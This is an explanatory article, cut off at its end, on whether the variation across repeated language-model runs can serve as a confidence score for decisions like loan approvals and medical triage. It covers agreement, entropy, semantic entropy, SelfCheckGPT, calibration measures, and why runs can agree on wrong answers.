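# Variance across repeated model runs as a confidence signal for AI-generated decisions

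## What are repeated runs, and why would their spread say anything about confidence?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates its answers partly by chance, so asking it the same question twice may produce different answers. Someone using a model to help with decisions can run the same case several times and use how much the answers differ as a measure of how far to trust the decision.

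A lender gives a model an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and asks whether to approve the loan, refuse it, or refer it to a loan officer. Over ten runs (a run is one complete answer to a given input), the model approves seven times, refuses twice and refers once. In a hospital, a nurse gives a model a short note about a man with sudden pain in his side and asks how soon he needs care. In nine of ten runs the model sends him to the emergency department, and in the other it suggests an appointment later in the week.

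The counts are illustrative, but tests of real models show the same behaviour. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) ran 32 constructed financial cases through several models. Anthropic's claude-opus-5 departed from its usual verdict in only one of 960 runs, when it changed a clear credit approval to "refer" because of one delinquency. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) submitted 50 written cases three times each to six commercial models. The most consistent, Ant Afu, recommended the same level of care in all three runs for 96% of cases, while the least consistent, Claude Opus 4.8, did so for 78%. In 3 of the 25 true emergencies, at least one of Claude Opus 4.8's runs recommended less than emergency care. A patient who asks once can't see how the answer varies between runs, which is why *Increasing Large Language Model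 Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* tested every model ten times on every case.

The majority answer is the one that the most runs give, even if that is under half of them. Agreement is the share of runs that give it, which is 0.7 for the loan and 0.9 for the patient. Spread is a looser term for how much the answers differ, however that is measured. The lender and the nurse would like to draw a comparative conclusion from these figures, that the patient's answer is safer to act on than the applicant's, and an absolute one, that agreement of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the answer is right. Neither follows from the counts alone, and the comparative conclusion can be true even when the absolute one is false.

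### How one input comes to have many answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*). A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until an end marker comes up or the text reaches a preset length. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. One draw can change the whole answer, because each token becomes part of the input to later steps. For example, a run that opens with an applicant's steady salary may end in approval, while another run on the same application that opens with a missed payment may end in refusal.

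Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters. The model first gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a model can choose between only two tokens, "approve" with a score of 2 and "refuse" with a score of 1. The probability of "approve" is 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100% and sampling becomes greedy decoding, although the output of hosted models sometimes varies between runs even then.

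Every input therefore has a distribution of answers. If $r$ is the reasoning a model writes before giving answer $a$ to input $x$, the probability of that answer is the sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it, $P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid x)$. Nobody can list every possible $r$, but each run is one draw from the distribution, so an answer's share of ten runs estimates its probability. The estimate is rough. If the true probability of "approve" is 0.7, another ten runs will often give six or eight approvals.

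The distribution also depends on settings unrelated to the applicant. Han ran a small model, llama3.2:3b, five times on each of the 32 cases. With the temperature at zero, average agreement was 1.00. With the temperature unset, it fell to 0.91 with chosen random seeds (the numbers that start the sequence of draws) and to 0.83 without them. An agreement of 0.9 from one system is therefore hard to compare with 0.9 from another. The user cannot always give both systems the same settings, since claude-opus-5 rejects any request that sets the temperature to zero.

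### What stays fixed when a question is repeated

Repetition can mean different things, and they measure different things. The table uses "weights" for the numbers inside a model that training sets.

| Kind of repetition | Held fixed | Left to vary | What disagreement reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | Weights, wording, facts of the case | Random draws | How evenly the model's answers divide |
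| Same model, reworded prompt | Weights, facts of the case | Wording, and usually the random draws | Sensitivity to wording |
| Separately trained models | Wording, facts of the case | Weights, and usually the random draws | Dependence on training data and on chance in training |

Repeated runs, in the strict sense, use the same model and the same prompt. A lender who relies on them alone may miss how much a decision depends on phrasing. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who wants 73,937 dollars for a holiday. The model rejected the application when it was written in casual language, and its reasoning treated the holiday as a red flag. It approved the application when it was written in formal language, and its reasoning rated the overall risk as very low. A single pair of answers cannot show that wording was the cause, since two runs on the casual version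 might also have differed. Showing that takes several runs of each version. But if each version gets the same verdict every time, repeated runs on either one alone will agree perfectly and hide the conflict.

Papers often use one name for both procedures. Xia and colleagues describe "consistency-based methods" that usually paraphrase the input before each new answer, and they count changing the temperature as another way to get varied answers. A published consistency score may therefore come from either procedure or both.

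Comparing separately trained models has a longer history in machine learning. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists deep ensembles among the representative methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty. A deep ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately and then compare. Xia and colleagues consider such methods hard to transfer to language models because these have too many parameters. The methods remain practical for small models, such as those common in credit scoring, where a lender can train many versions on different samples of the same data. The disagreement among those versions is retraining variance, and it can be large even if each version gives the same answer every time it runs.

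Users of a hosted model can go from repeating runs on one release to repeating them across several without noticing. Han put the 32 cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release's majority answers matched the original ones in every case. After that, agreement fell to 0.906, and every verdict that changed became more cautious. A bank that spread its ten runs over half a year would be mixing random variation from sampling with differences between models.

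### From majority vote to confidence score

Repeated runs came into use to improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 solutions per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

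One of their examples shows where the gain comes from. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The greedy solution left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions used different arithmetic and both got the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, generally lead to the same final answer more often than faulty ones do.

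They also tried other kinds of repetition. LaMDA-137B, an older Google model, solved 17.1% of the GSM8K problems in a single greedy run. A vote over 40 reorderings of the examples in the prompt raised that to 19.2%, and a vote over 40 sampled runs raised it to 27.7%. Voting among several different models did much worse than voting among samples from one model. These results are about accuracy rather than confidence, but they are a good reason not to assume that different kinds of repetition are interchangeable.

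If sound reasoning converges and faulty reasoning scatters, then scattered answers are a warning that the majority answer may be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the share of runs giving the majority answer correlated highly with accuracy, and they suggested using it to estimate the model's uncertainty. Later work made this share the main result, including a measure of agreement called "sampling repetition", which Xia and colleagues credit to Cole and colleagues (2023). *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared agreement across samples with the confidence that models state in words and with readings of their internal activity. It found that agreement was the most informative single signal, though it required about ten times as much computation.

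Yet repeated runs don't check the answer against the world. Ten runs estimate the model's distribution of answers, and ten thousand would estimate it almost exactly, but no number of runs adds evidence about whether this applicant will repay or what is causing this man's pain. If the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, further runs will mostly repeat it. A wrong answer that comes back in all or nearly all runs is a repeated error. In a test by Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, plain gpt-5.2 misjudged the urgency of 12 out of 50 telephone triage cases on all ten runs.

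Agreement can even rise because a system has stopped distinguishing between cases. Han linked copies of a model in a chain, each reading reports from earlier ones, and average agreement rose from 0.750 with five copies to 0.875 with forty. With forty copies, the chain gave all eight money-laundering cases in the test the same verdict, "escalate", whereas a single copy had split them between "escalate" and "clear". Repeated runs measure how settled the model is on an answer, and *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) likewise describes its own confidence score as a measure of "answer stability".

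### Doubt in the case and gaps in the model

When runs disagree, the cause may be the case itself or the model. Uncertainty that comes from the case is called aleatoric. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of tomorrow's temperature, which no amount of training could make certain because the weather is partly random. Xia and colleagues extend the term to cover vague or incomplete prompts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own lack of knowledge. To illustrate it, Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. It answered 6, but the correct digit is 5, and more training on this fact would remove the uncertainty.

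A split of seven, two and one on the loan file could mean that the applicant is a borderline case on whom experienced loan officers would also disagree, or that the model's training data included too few people who, like him, live on a foreign pension. More information, such as a missing payslip or blood test, can settle some doubts about a case, though others will remain whoever decides. A gap in the model's knowledge is a reason to hand the file to someone who knows about foreign pensions. The level of agreement alone does not show which remedy fits. Every run also uses the same weights and so lacks the same knowledge, which means the runs may produce different guesses or all repeat the same wrong one. If they all repeat it, their agreement will not reveal the gap.

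### How to grade a confidence score

We can only tell whether agreement between runs is a useful confidence signal by comparing it with known answers. Suppose a lender runs a model ten times on each of 100 old loan files and treats an experienced loan officer's verdicts as correct. The counts below are invented. The last two columns show what happens if the system decides every file at or above that row's level of agreement and leaves the rest to a person.

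| Agreement | Files | Majority answer right | Share right | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 46 | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 80% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 100% | 23% |

Calibration is the match between a score and the observed share of correct answers at that score. Here it is imperfect, since files with agreement of 0.8 turn out right 70% of the time, and unanimous ones 92%. Expected calibration error condenses the mismatch into one number. It sorts the cases into groups by score, takes the gap between average score and share right in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

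$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{average score}_b\bigr|$$

For the loan files that gives 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.09. Zero would be perfect.

Ranking ability is how well a score places right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correctly decided file has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrongly decided one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC for the loan files is about 0.75.

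A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the lender halved every agreement figure, AUROC would stay at 0.75 because the order of the files would not change, but the calibration error would rise from 0.09 to 0.34. If the lender instead gave every file a score of 0.77, the overall share of right answers, calibration would be perfect, but AUROC would be 0.5 because the score would no longer distinguish between files. The comparative conclusion that the lender and the nurse hoped for therefore requires ranking ability, while the absolute one requires calibration.

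A system with a reject option can decline to decide some cases. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides, and its selective risk is the error rate among those. If the model decides all 100 loan files, it gets 23 wrong. If it leaves the 20 files with the least agreement across runs to a loan officer, coverage drops to 80% and selective risk to 16%. If it decides only the unanimous files, coverage is 50% and selective risk is 8%. Plotting these pairs for every possible cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve. A score with no ranking ability would give a roughly flat curve at 23%, because the declined files would be wrong about as often as the rest. The curve for the loan files falls as coverage shrinks, but it stops at 8% because four of the unanimous files are wrong. Agreement cannot go above 1.0, so no stricter cut-off can separate those four from the 46 that are right.

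## How is the spread turned into a number?

Agreement depends only on how many runs gave the most common answer. Two loan files that are each approved in seven of ten runs have the same agreement, even if the remaining three runs all refuse the first applicant but give three different answers for the second. Other measures use the count for every answer, so they can rank the same files differently.

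### Four measures for a fixed list of answers

Ten runs on the loan file give seven approvals, two refusals and one request for more documents. If $n$ is the number of runs and $n_k$ is the number that give answer $k$, then the share for answer $k$ is $p_k = n_k/n$. The three shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mirror-Consistency*, set out agreement alongside the gap between the two most frequent answers. If $p_{(1)}$ is the largest share and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest, then

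$$\text{agreement} = p_{(1)} = 0.70, \qquad \text{gap} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} = 0.70 - 0.20 = 0.50$$

The gap measures how clearly the majority answer won. A tie of five approvals and five refusals gives a gap of zero, although agreement is still 0.5.

Entropy measures how unpredictable the answers are. An answer with share $p$ has a "surprise" of $-\ln p$, which is 0.36 for approval, 1.61 for refusal and 2.30 for the request for documents. Entropy is the average surprise, with each answer weighted by its share:

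$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when all runs agree and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when the runs divide evenly among $K$ options. For three options the maximum is 1.10, so this file's entropy is 0.73 of the maximum. Because entropy rises with disagreement, a system that needs a confidence score has to reverse it, for example by taking 1 − 0.73 = 0.27.

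Pairwise agreement is the chance that two different runs, picked at random from the ten, give the same answer. Ten runs make 90 ordered pairs. Both members approve in 7 × 6 = 42 of them and both refuse in 2 × 1 = 2, while the single request for documents has nothing to match:

$$\text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{44}{90} = 0.49$$

One can easily extend this measure to answers that are only partly alike by averaging the similarity of each pair instead of counting exact matches.

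Shorinwa and colleagues report that some researchers use "confidence" for a score tied to one answer and "uncertainty" for a score tied to the input, while many others treat the two as near-opposites. The distinction matters when the final answer does not come from the vote. Xia and colleagues note that some systems instead return one extra answer generated at a low temperature. If that answer is to refuse the loan, the entropy of the ten runs is still 0.80, but only two of them gave the same answer.

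### The same threshold on different scales

The table shows the four measures for six possible outcomes of ten runs. Each triple gives the votes for the three answers, from most to least common.

| Votes | Agreement | Gap | Entropy (nats) | Entropy as share of maximum | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 9–1–0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
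| 7–3–0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 7–2–1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 5–5–0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 4–3–3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

A 7–2–1 file is safer than a 7–3–0 file when measured by the gap, because the runner-up is further behind, but less safe when measured by entropy or pairwise agreement. Even a tie between two answers has lower entropy than 7–2–1, and so counts as more settled, though few lenders would rather act on the tie. Rare answers add a lot to entropy. The single request for documents accounts for 0.23 of the 7–2–1 file's entropy of 0.80.

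Suppose the lender sets a deferral threshold, the score below which a file goes to a person, at 0.7. If the score is agreement, the system needs seven matching runs to decide a file itself. If the score is the gap, it needs nine, or eight if the other two runs differ from each other. Pairwise agreement and reversed entropy both require nine. A threshold copied from a system that uses another measure can therefore change which files go to a person, even though the runs are identical.

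The choice also affects calibration. When Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-turbo 20 times on each GSM8K problem, the expected calibration error was 0.081 with agreement as the confidence score and 0.170 with the gap. For Qwen-turbo, the gap had the lower error, 0.127 against 0.154 for agreement. The gap is never larger than agreement, so using it lowers the score of every case that is not unanimous. That helps when agreement overstates accuracy, as it did for Qwen-turbo, and can hurt when it does not. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* (Lyu et al., 2025) tests eleven models on nine sets of reasoning problems and offers guidance on which measure suits which kind of model.

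The lowest possible agreement score depends on the number of options. In ten runs, agreement can't fall below 0.5 with two options, 0.4 with three or 0.2 with five. On a yes-or-no question, 0.7 is weak evidence of any preference, because ten tosses of a fair coin give seven or more on one side about a third of the time. With five options, 0.7 is well above the 0.2 that an even split would give.

Dividing entropy by its maximum removes part of this problem, but someone has to decide which options count. The entropy of the 7–3–0 file is 0.56 of the maximum if all three answers the lender allows are counted (a divisor of $\ln 3$), and 0.88 if only the two that occurred are counted ($\ln 2$). Counting only the answers that occurred also makes the divisor change from file to file.

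### Levels and amounts

All four measures treat any two different answers as equally different. That is reasonable for "refuse" and "ask for documents", but not for levels of urgency. Suppose a hospital numbers its levels from 1 to 5, where 1 is home care, 2 is an appointment within the week, 3 is a same-day doctor's visit, 4 is the emergency department, and 5 is an ambulance. The first patient below is the man with pain in his side, and the other two are new.

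| Ten runs | Agreement | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 emergency department, 1 appointment within the week | 0.9 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 7 emergency department, 3 ambulance | 0.7 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 7 emergency department, 3 home care | 0.7 | 1.45 | 3 |

The range is the highest level minus the lowest. The standard deviation measures the typical distance of the runs from their mean $\bar{x}$:

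$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Agreement, gap, entropy and pairwise agreement are identical for the two patients with a 7–3 split, even though one goes to hospital whichever run the nurse follows and the other might stay at home. The standard deviation is three times as large for the patient who might stay at home. It also reverses the order of the first two patients. The man with nine matching runs has the higher agreement but also the wider spread, because the one run that differs is two levels away from the other nine.

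Standard deviation assumes that the steps between levels are equal. It counts the step from home care to an appointment the same as the step from the emergency department to an ambulance, which is a medical judgement. It also ignores direction, so three runs that are too cautious count the same as three that are too relaxed by the same number of levels. The range depends only on the two most extreme runs, and adding runs can never shrink it. A hospital that knows how much worse some disagreements are than others can assign a penalty to each pair of levels and average the penalties over all pairs of runs.

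Verbal scales have an order too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) had models choose phrases for likelihood and uncertainty, such as "somewhat uncertain" or "highly certain", ten times per scenario using the same prompt wording. Its consistency score measures how often a model picked the same phrase. A separate test checked whether the choices followed the order of the phrases, so that "likely" went with higher values than "unlikely". A model could choose phrases consistently and still be miscalibrated.

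Exact matching can fail completely for numeric outputs. Suppose ten runs estimate an applicant's probability of default, in per cent, as 4.1, 4.3, 4.6, 4.8, 4.9, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.7 and 5.9. No two are equal, so agreement is 0.1 and entropy is at its maximum for ten runs. But the standard deviation is only 0.58 percentage points. Xia and colleagues describe the sample variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, as an estimate of the model's underlying uncertainty, and they illustrate it with a bell-shaped distribution of answers. That illustration is misleading if half the runs give 2% and half give 18%, because no run gave the mean of 10%.

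Agreement on the decision also depends on the lender's cut-off. If the lender refuses applicants above 10%, all ten runs lead to approval and agreement is 1.0. If it refuses those above 5%, the same runs produce five approvals and five refusals. The lender needs to measure the spread of the decisions as well as the spread of the estimates, because a small variation in the estimate is most likely to change the decision near the cut-off.

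### Grouping free text by meaning

A model that writes its answer in sentences may never repeat itself word for word. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model that wavers between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". Counted as strings of words, these are two answers, but they have one meaning. Their remedy, semantic entropy, measures the spread over meanings in four steps:

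1. The model answers the same question several times, ten in most of their tests.
2. A smaller language model tests pairs of answers for entailment, which holds when the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of the other. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. The test includes the question, because the bare word "Paris" entails nothing about France.
3. A program sorts the answers into clusters. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, adds it where entailment holds in both directions, and otherwise starts a new cluster.
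4. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$ and computes the entropy of the totals for the input $x$:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", there would be nothing to merge and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

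Step 4 requires the model's token probabilities, which some providers withhold. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore added a discrete version that uses each cluster's share of the runs instead. They report that it performs about as well as the version with probabilities. If a program groups ten written loan recommendations into clusters of seven, two and one, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.80, the same as before.

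Scores published under the same name may not be comparable. For step 4, Kuhn and colleagues print an estimator that averages the negative logarithms of the cluster probabilities with equal weight. The 2024 version rescales the cluster probabilities to add up to 1 and weights each negative logarithm by its probability. For two clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first estimator gives 1.20 and the 2024 version gives 0.33.

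Longer answers need more preparation, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers then computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim, and averaged the results across questions to score the claim.

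### When the grouping is wrong

Every clustering mistake changes the score, even though the model's answers stay the same. Suppose seven of the ten written recommendations favour the loan, but three of those seven add "provided his income is confirmed". A strict program might put those three in a separate cluster. The counts become four, three, two and one, agreement drops from 0.7 to 0.4, and entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28. A loose program might instead group the request for documents with the approvals, which raises agreement to 0.8 and lowers entropy to 0.50.

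Farquhar and colleagues found a case of overly fine grouping when they asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers said 1998 and others said 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test separated them and the score wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Most readers would say the answers agree, but a court deciding whether someone missed a deadline might not, so no general-purpose test of equivalence can be right for every use.

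Kuhn and colleagues compared the grouping with their own judgement on 300 answers from each of two question sets. The two agreed on 92.7% of answers for TriviaQA and about 95% for CoQA, whose questions refer to a short passage. In a sample generated at a temperature of 1.5, agreement fell to 61% because many answers had become nonsensical strings of words from the passage. A user who raises the temperature to get more varied answers may therefore be measuring the grouping program's errors.

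The clusters can also depend on the order in which the program processes the answers. If A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, but an imperfect test may judge A and C to be different. If the program compares each new answer with only one member of each cluster, the grouping can therefore depend on which member it uses. Kuhn and colleagues say this caused no noticeable problem in practice. For decisions, the simplest precaution is to have the model end with one verdict from a fixed list, so that a program can count verdicts without interpreting prose.

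### SelfCheckGPT and its successors

Semantic entropy gives one score to a question, while *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), from around the same time, scores each sentence of a particular answer. The model writes that answer at a temperature of zero and 20 more at a temperature of 1. A program then checks how consistent each sentence of the original is with the 20 samples. The idea is that facts the model has learned will recur across the samples, while invented ones will vary.

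They tried five ways of making the comparison. One looks for the most similar sentence in each sample, another turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers, and a third looks for words that are rare in the samples. A fourth uses an entailment model to estimate whether each sample contradicts the sentence. The fifth asks a language model whether the sample supports the sentence, and it scores "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score for sentence $i$ is the average over the $N$ samples:

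$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If 15 samples support a sentence, four do not and one reply is unclear, the unclear reply counts as half and the score is 4.5/20 = 0.225, where higher means more doubtful. A true detail that the other samples leave out can also raise this score, because "not supported" covers omission as well as contradiction. The entailment version measures contradiction instead, but it discards the "neutral" category, so its score for an omitted detail depends on whatever weight remains on "supports" and "contradicts".

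Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote about people and other topics from Wikipedia. Human annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. Averaged over each passage, scores from the question-asking version correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings. The entailment version reached 0.74 with less computation. GPT-3 is now several generations old.

Later methods change how programs compare the answers. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends the word-frequency approach by adding up the probabilities of words with very similar meanings, so that a synonym does not look like a rare claim. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy from the established theory of uncertainty in classification, which it says the original work lacked. Xia and colleagues describe a method by Lin and colleagues (2024)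 that treats answers as points in a network linked by their similarity. Another, by Nikitin and colleagues (2024), also accounts for the distance between clusters. Like standard deviation for urgency levels, it reflects how far apart the answers are, so "approve" can count as closer to "approve with conditions" than to "refuse".

### Do automatic scores match human judgement?

Since scores for free text depend on how a program measures similarity, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, compared such scores with people's ratings. They took 50 questions from CoQA and 50 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Three small open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, each answered about a third of these, ten times apiece. This gave 1,000 answers and, excluding duplicates, 2,938 pairs. The researchers recruited 2,976 people in the United States to rate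 five pairs each on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). At least five people rated every pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings before averaging the rest.

They then averaged similarity over all pairs of answers to a prompt. If every pair scored either 0 or 1, the average would equal the pairwise agreement in the loan example, so the human ratings give a graded version of the same measure.

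For single pairs, four automatic similarity measures had rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.75 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. The best was the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Results varied by model and type of prompt. For Llama, the encoder's correlation was 0.91 on CoQA but 0.70 on the real conversations, and for Mistral it was only slightly above 0.5 on both. Averaging over the ten answers raised the encoder's overall correlation to about 0.8, still the highest of the existing methods and higher than semantic entropy's. The task may partly explain semantic entropy's lower correlation, because the raters could judge two answers to be partly similar, while semantic entropy either puts them in the same cluster or doesn't.

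Wu and colleagues also combined 16 statistics based on the model's token scores, which matched the encoder without repeated runs. However, they had to fit the combination to human ratings, and users of a closed model may not have access to the token scores. The answers averaged only about 53 tokens, so the results may not hold for a full page of reasoning about a loan.

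## Under what conditions should the spread track error?

Repeating a run does not test whether the answer is correct, so the spread across runs can indicate errors only if wrong answers vary more from run to run than right ones do. Whether they do depends on how the model's answers are distributed on each case and on which cases the system receives.

### From many runs to a right answer

Call the answer with the highest probability $P(a \mid x)$ on an input $x$ the model's favourite:

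$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a P(a \mid x)$$

As the number of runs grows, the majority answer settles on the answer the model is most likely to give, provided that the runs are independent and no other answer is equally likely. The majority answer is then right only if the model's most likely answer is correct.

The mathematics comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) extends to language models. If jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict. Repeated runs meet the independence condition more easily than human jurors do, because each run is a fresh draw from the same distribution. The accuracy condition is harder to meet, because it has to hold on each case separately. A model that is right in 72% of its runs overall might be right in every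 run on 72% of cases and in none on the rest. Voting would then leave its accuracy at 72%, however many runs it used.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote even if the model gives it less than half the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but gives diverse wrong answers. If seven wrong answers each have a probability of 0.1, a vote over many runs picks the right one. Agreement would be only about 0.3, so most deferral thresholds would send the case to a person even though the vote is correct.

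A right answer with a slightly higher probability can still lose the vote if one wrong answer is more likely. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 checked factual claims. On one claim, it gave the right verdict with probability 0.34 and a particular wrong verdict with probability 0.56. The paper measures difficulty as the probability of the most likely wrong answer minus that of the right one, which is −0.2 for the model with seven scattered wrong answers and +0.22 for the factual claim. With enough runs, voting picks the right answer only if this difference is negative. Nobody can calculate the difference from the runs alone, because that requires knowing the right answer.

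### Scatter and a wrong favourite

Statisticians divide prediction error into variance, which comes from scatter, and bias, which comes from aiming at the wrong place. For a choice between options, the variance $v(x)$ is the probability that a single run differs from the favourite, and there is bias when the favourite itself is wrong. With two options, the chance that a single run is wrong is

$$\text{error}(x) = \begin{cases} v(x) & \text{if the favourite is right} \\ 1 - v(x) & \text{if the favourite is wrong} \end{cases}$$

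Suppose a model can only approve or refuse each of two loan files. Each run has a 0.6 chance of being right on file A but only a 0.1 chance on file B, where it has a 0.9 chance of giving the wrong verdict.

| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one run is right | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Favourite | Right | Wrong |
| Average agreement over 25 runs | About 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Chance that the majority of 25 runs is right | 85% | Less than one in a million |

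The 85% is the chance of at least 13 right answers in 25 runs:

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{25-k} = 0.846$$

Ranking the files by agreement puts them in the wrong order. A lender who relies on it will act on file B and send file A to a loan officer, although the majority answer on A is probably right. Majority voting also lowers accuracy on B, from one in ten for a single run to less than one in a hundred for five runs, because the right answers come only from runs that depart from the usual answer, and those runs are nearly always outvoted.

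Agreement measures only how little the runs scatter, so it is high both when the model is reliably right and when it is reliably wrong. Runs can agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, simulated votes in which every run drew independently from a fixed answer preference for each question. For GPT-4.1, this reproduced 81–93% of the agreement behind wrong majority answers on a multiple-choice science test, and 59–78% on a maths competition with open answers.

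### One hundred cases

A small population shows how far deferral can help. The counts are invented, and "settled" means that nearly all runs give the same answer.

| Group | Cases | Agreement | Wrong majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled and right | 60 | Near 1 | 0 |
| Split evenly between the right answer and a wrong one | 25 | Near 0.5 | 12.5 on average |
| Settled and wrong | 15 | Near 1 | 15 |

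If the system decides everything, it makes 27.5 errors in 100 cases. If it defers the split cases, it decides 75 and gets 15 of them wrong, so coverage is 75% and selective risk is 20%. Deferring helps because the split cases have an error rate of 50%. But a stricter threshold can't lower the selective risk any further, because the 15 wrong cases have the same agreement score as the 60 right ones.

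More runs would help a little with the sorting. In ten runs, an evenly split case gives eight or more matching answers about 11% of the time, so two or three of the 25 would look fairly settled by chance. A longer series would correct that, but the 15 errors would remain, even if the split cases leaned towards the right answer and a majority vote over many runs got all 25 right.

The AUROC of agreement in this population is about 0.64, slightly better than chance. The expected calibration error is 0.15, all from the settled cases, where the agreement score is 1 but 80% of the decisions are correct.

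Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) directly tested the assumption behind such scores in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. In its most practical form, their hypothesis is that a right answer resembles the model's other answers to the same question more than a wrong answer does. They measured how similar pairs of answers were and compared the averages for right and wrong answers. The pattern was common across eight datasets covering question answering, summarising and writing database queries.

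That finding is compatible with many cases where the runs agree on a wrong answer. In the population of 100, a correct run gives the same answer as the other runs on its case 91% of the time on average, and a wrong run does so 77% of the time. The hypothesis holds on average, but the 15 errors are undetectable from the spread. Xiao and colleagues themselves call a dataset-wide average problematic for judging these methods, since users must apply them to one question at a time.

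### What a guarantee for majority voting certifies

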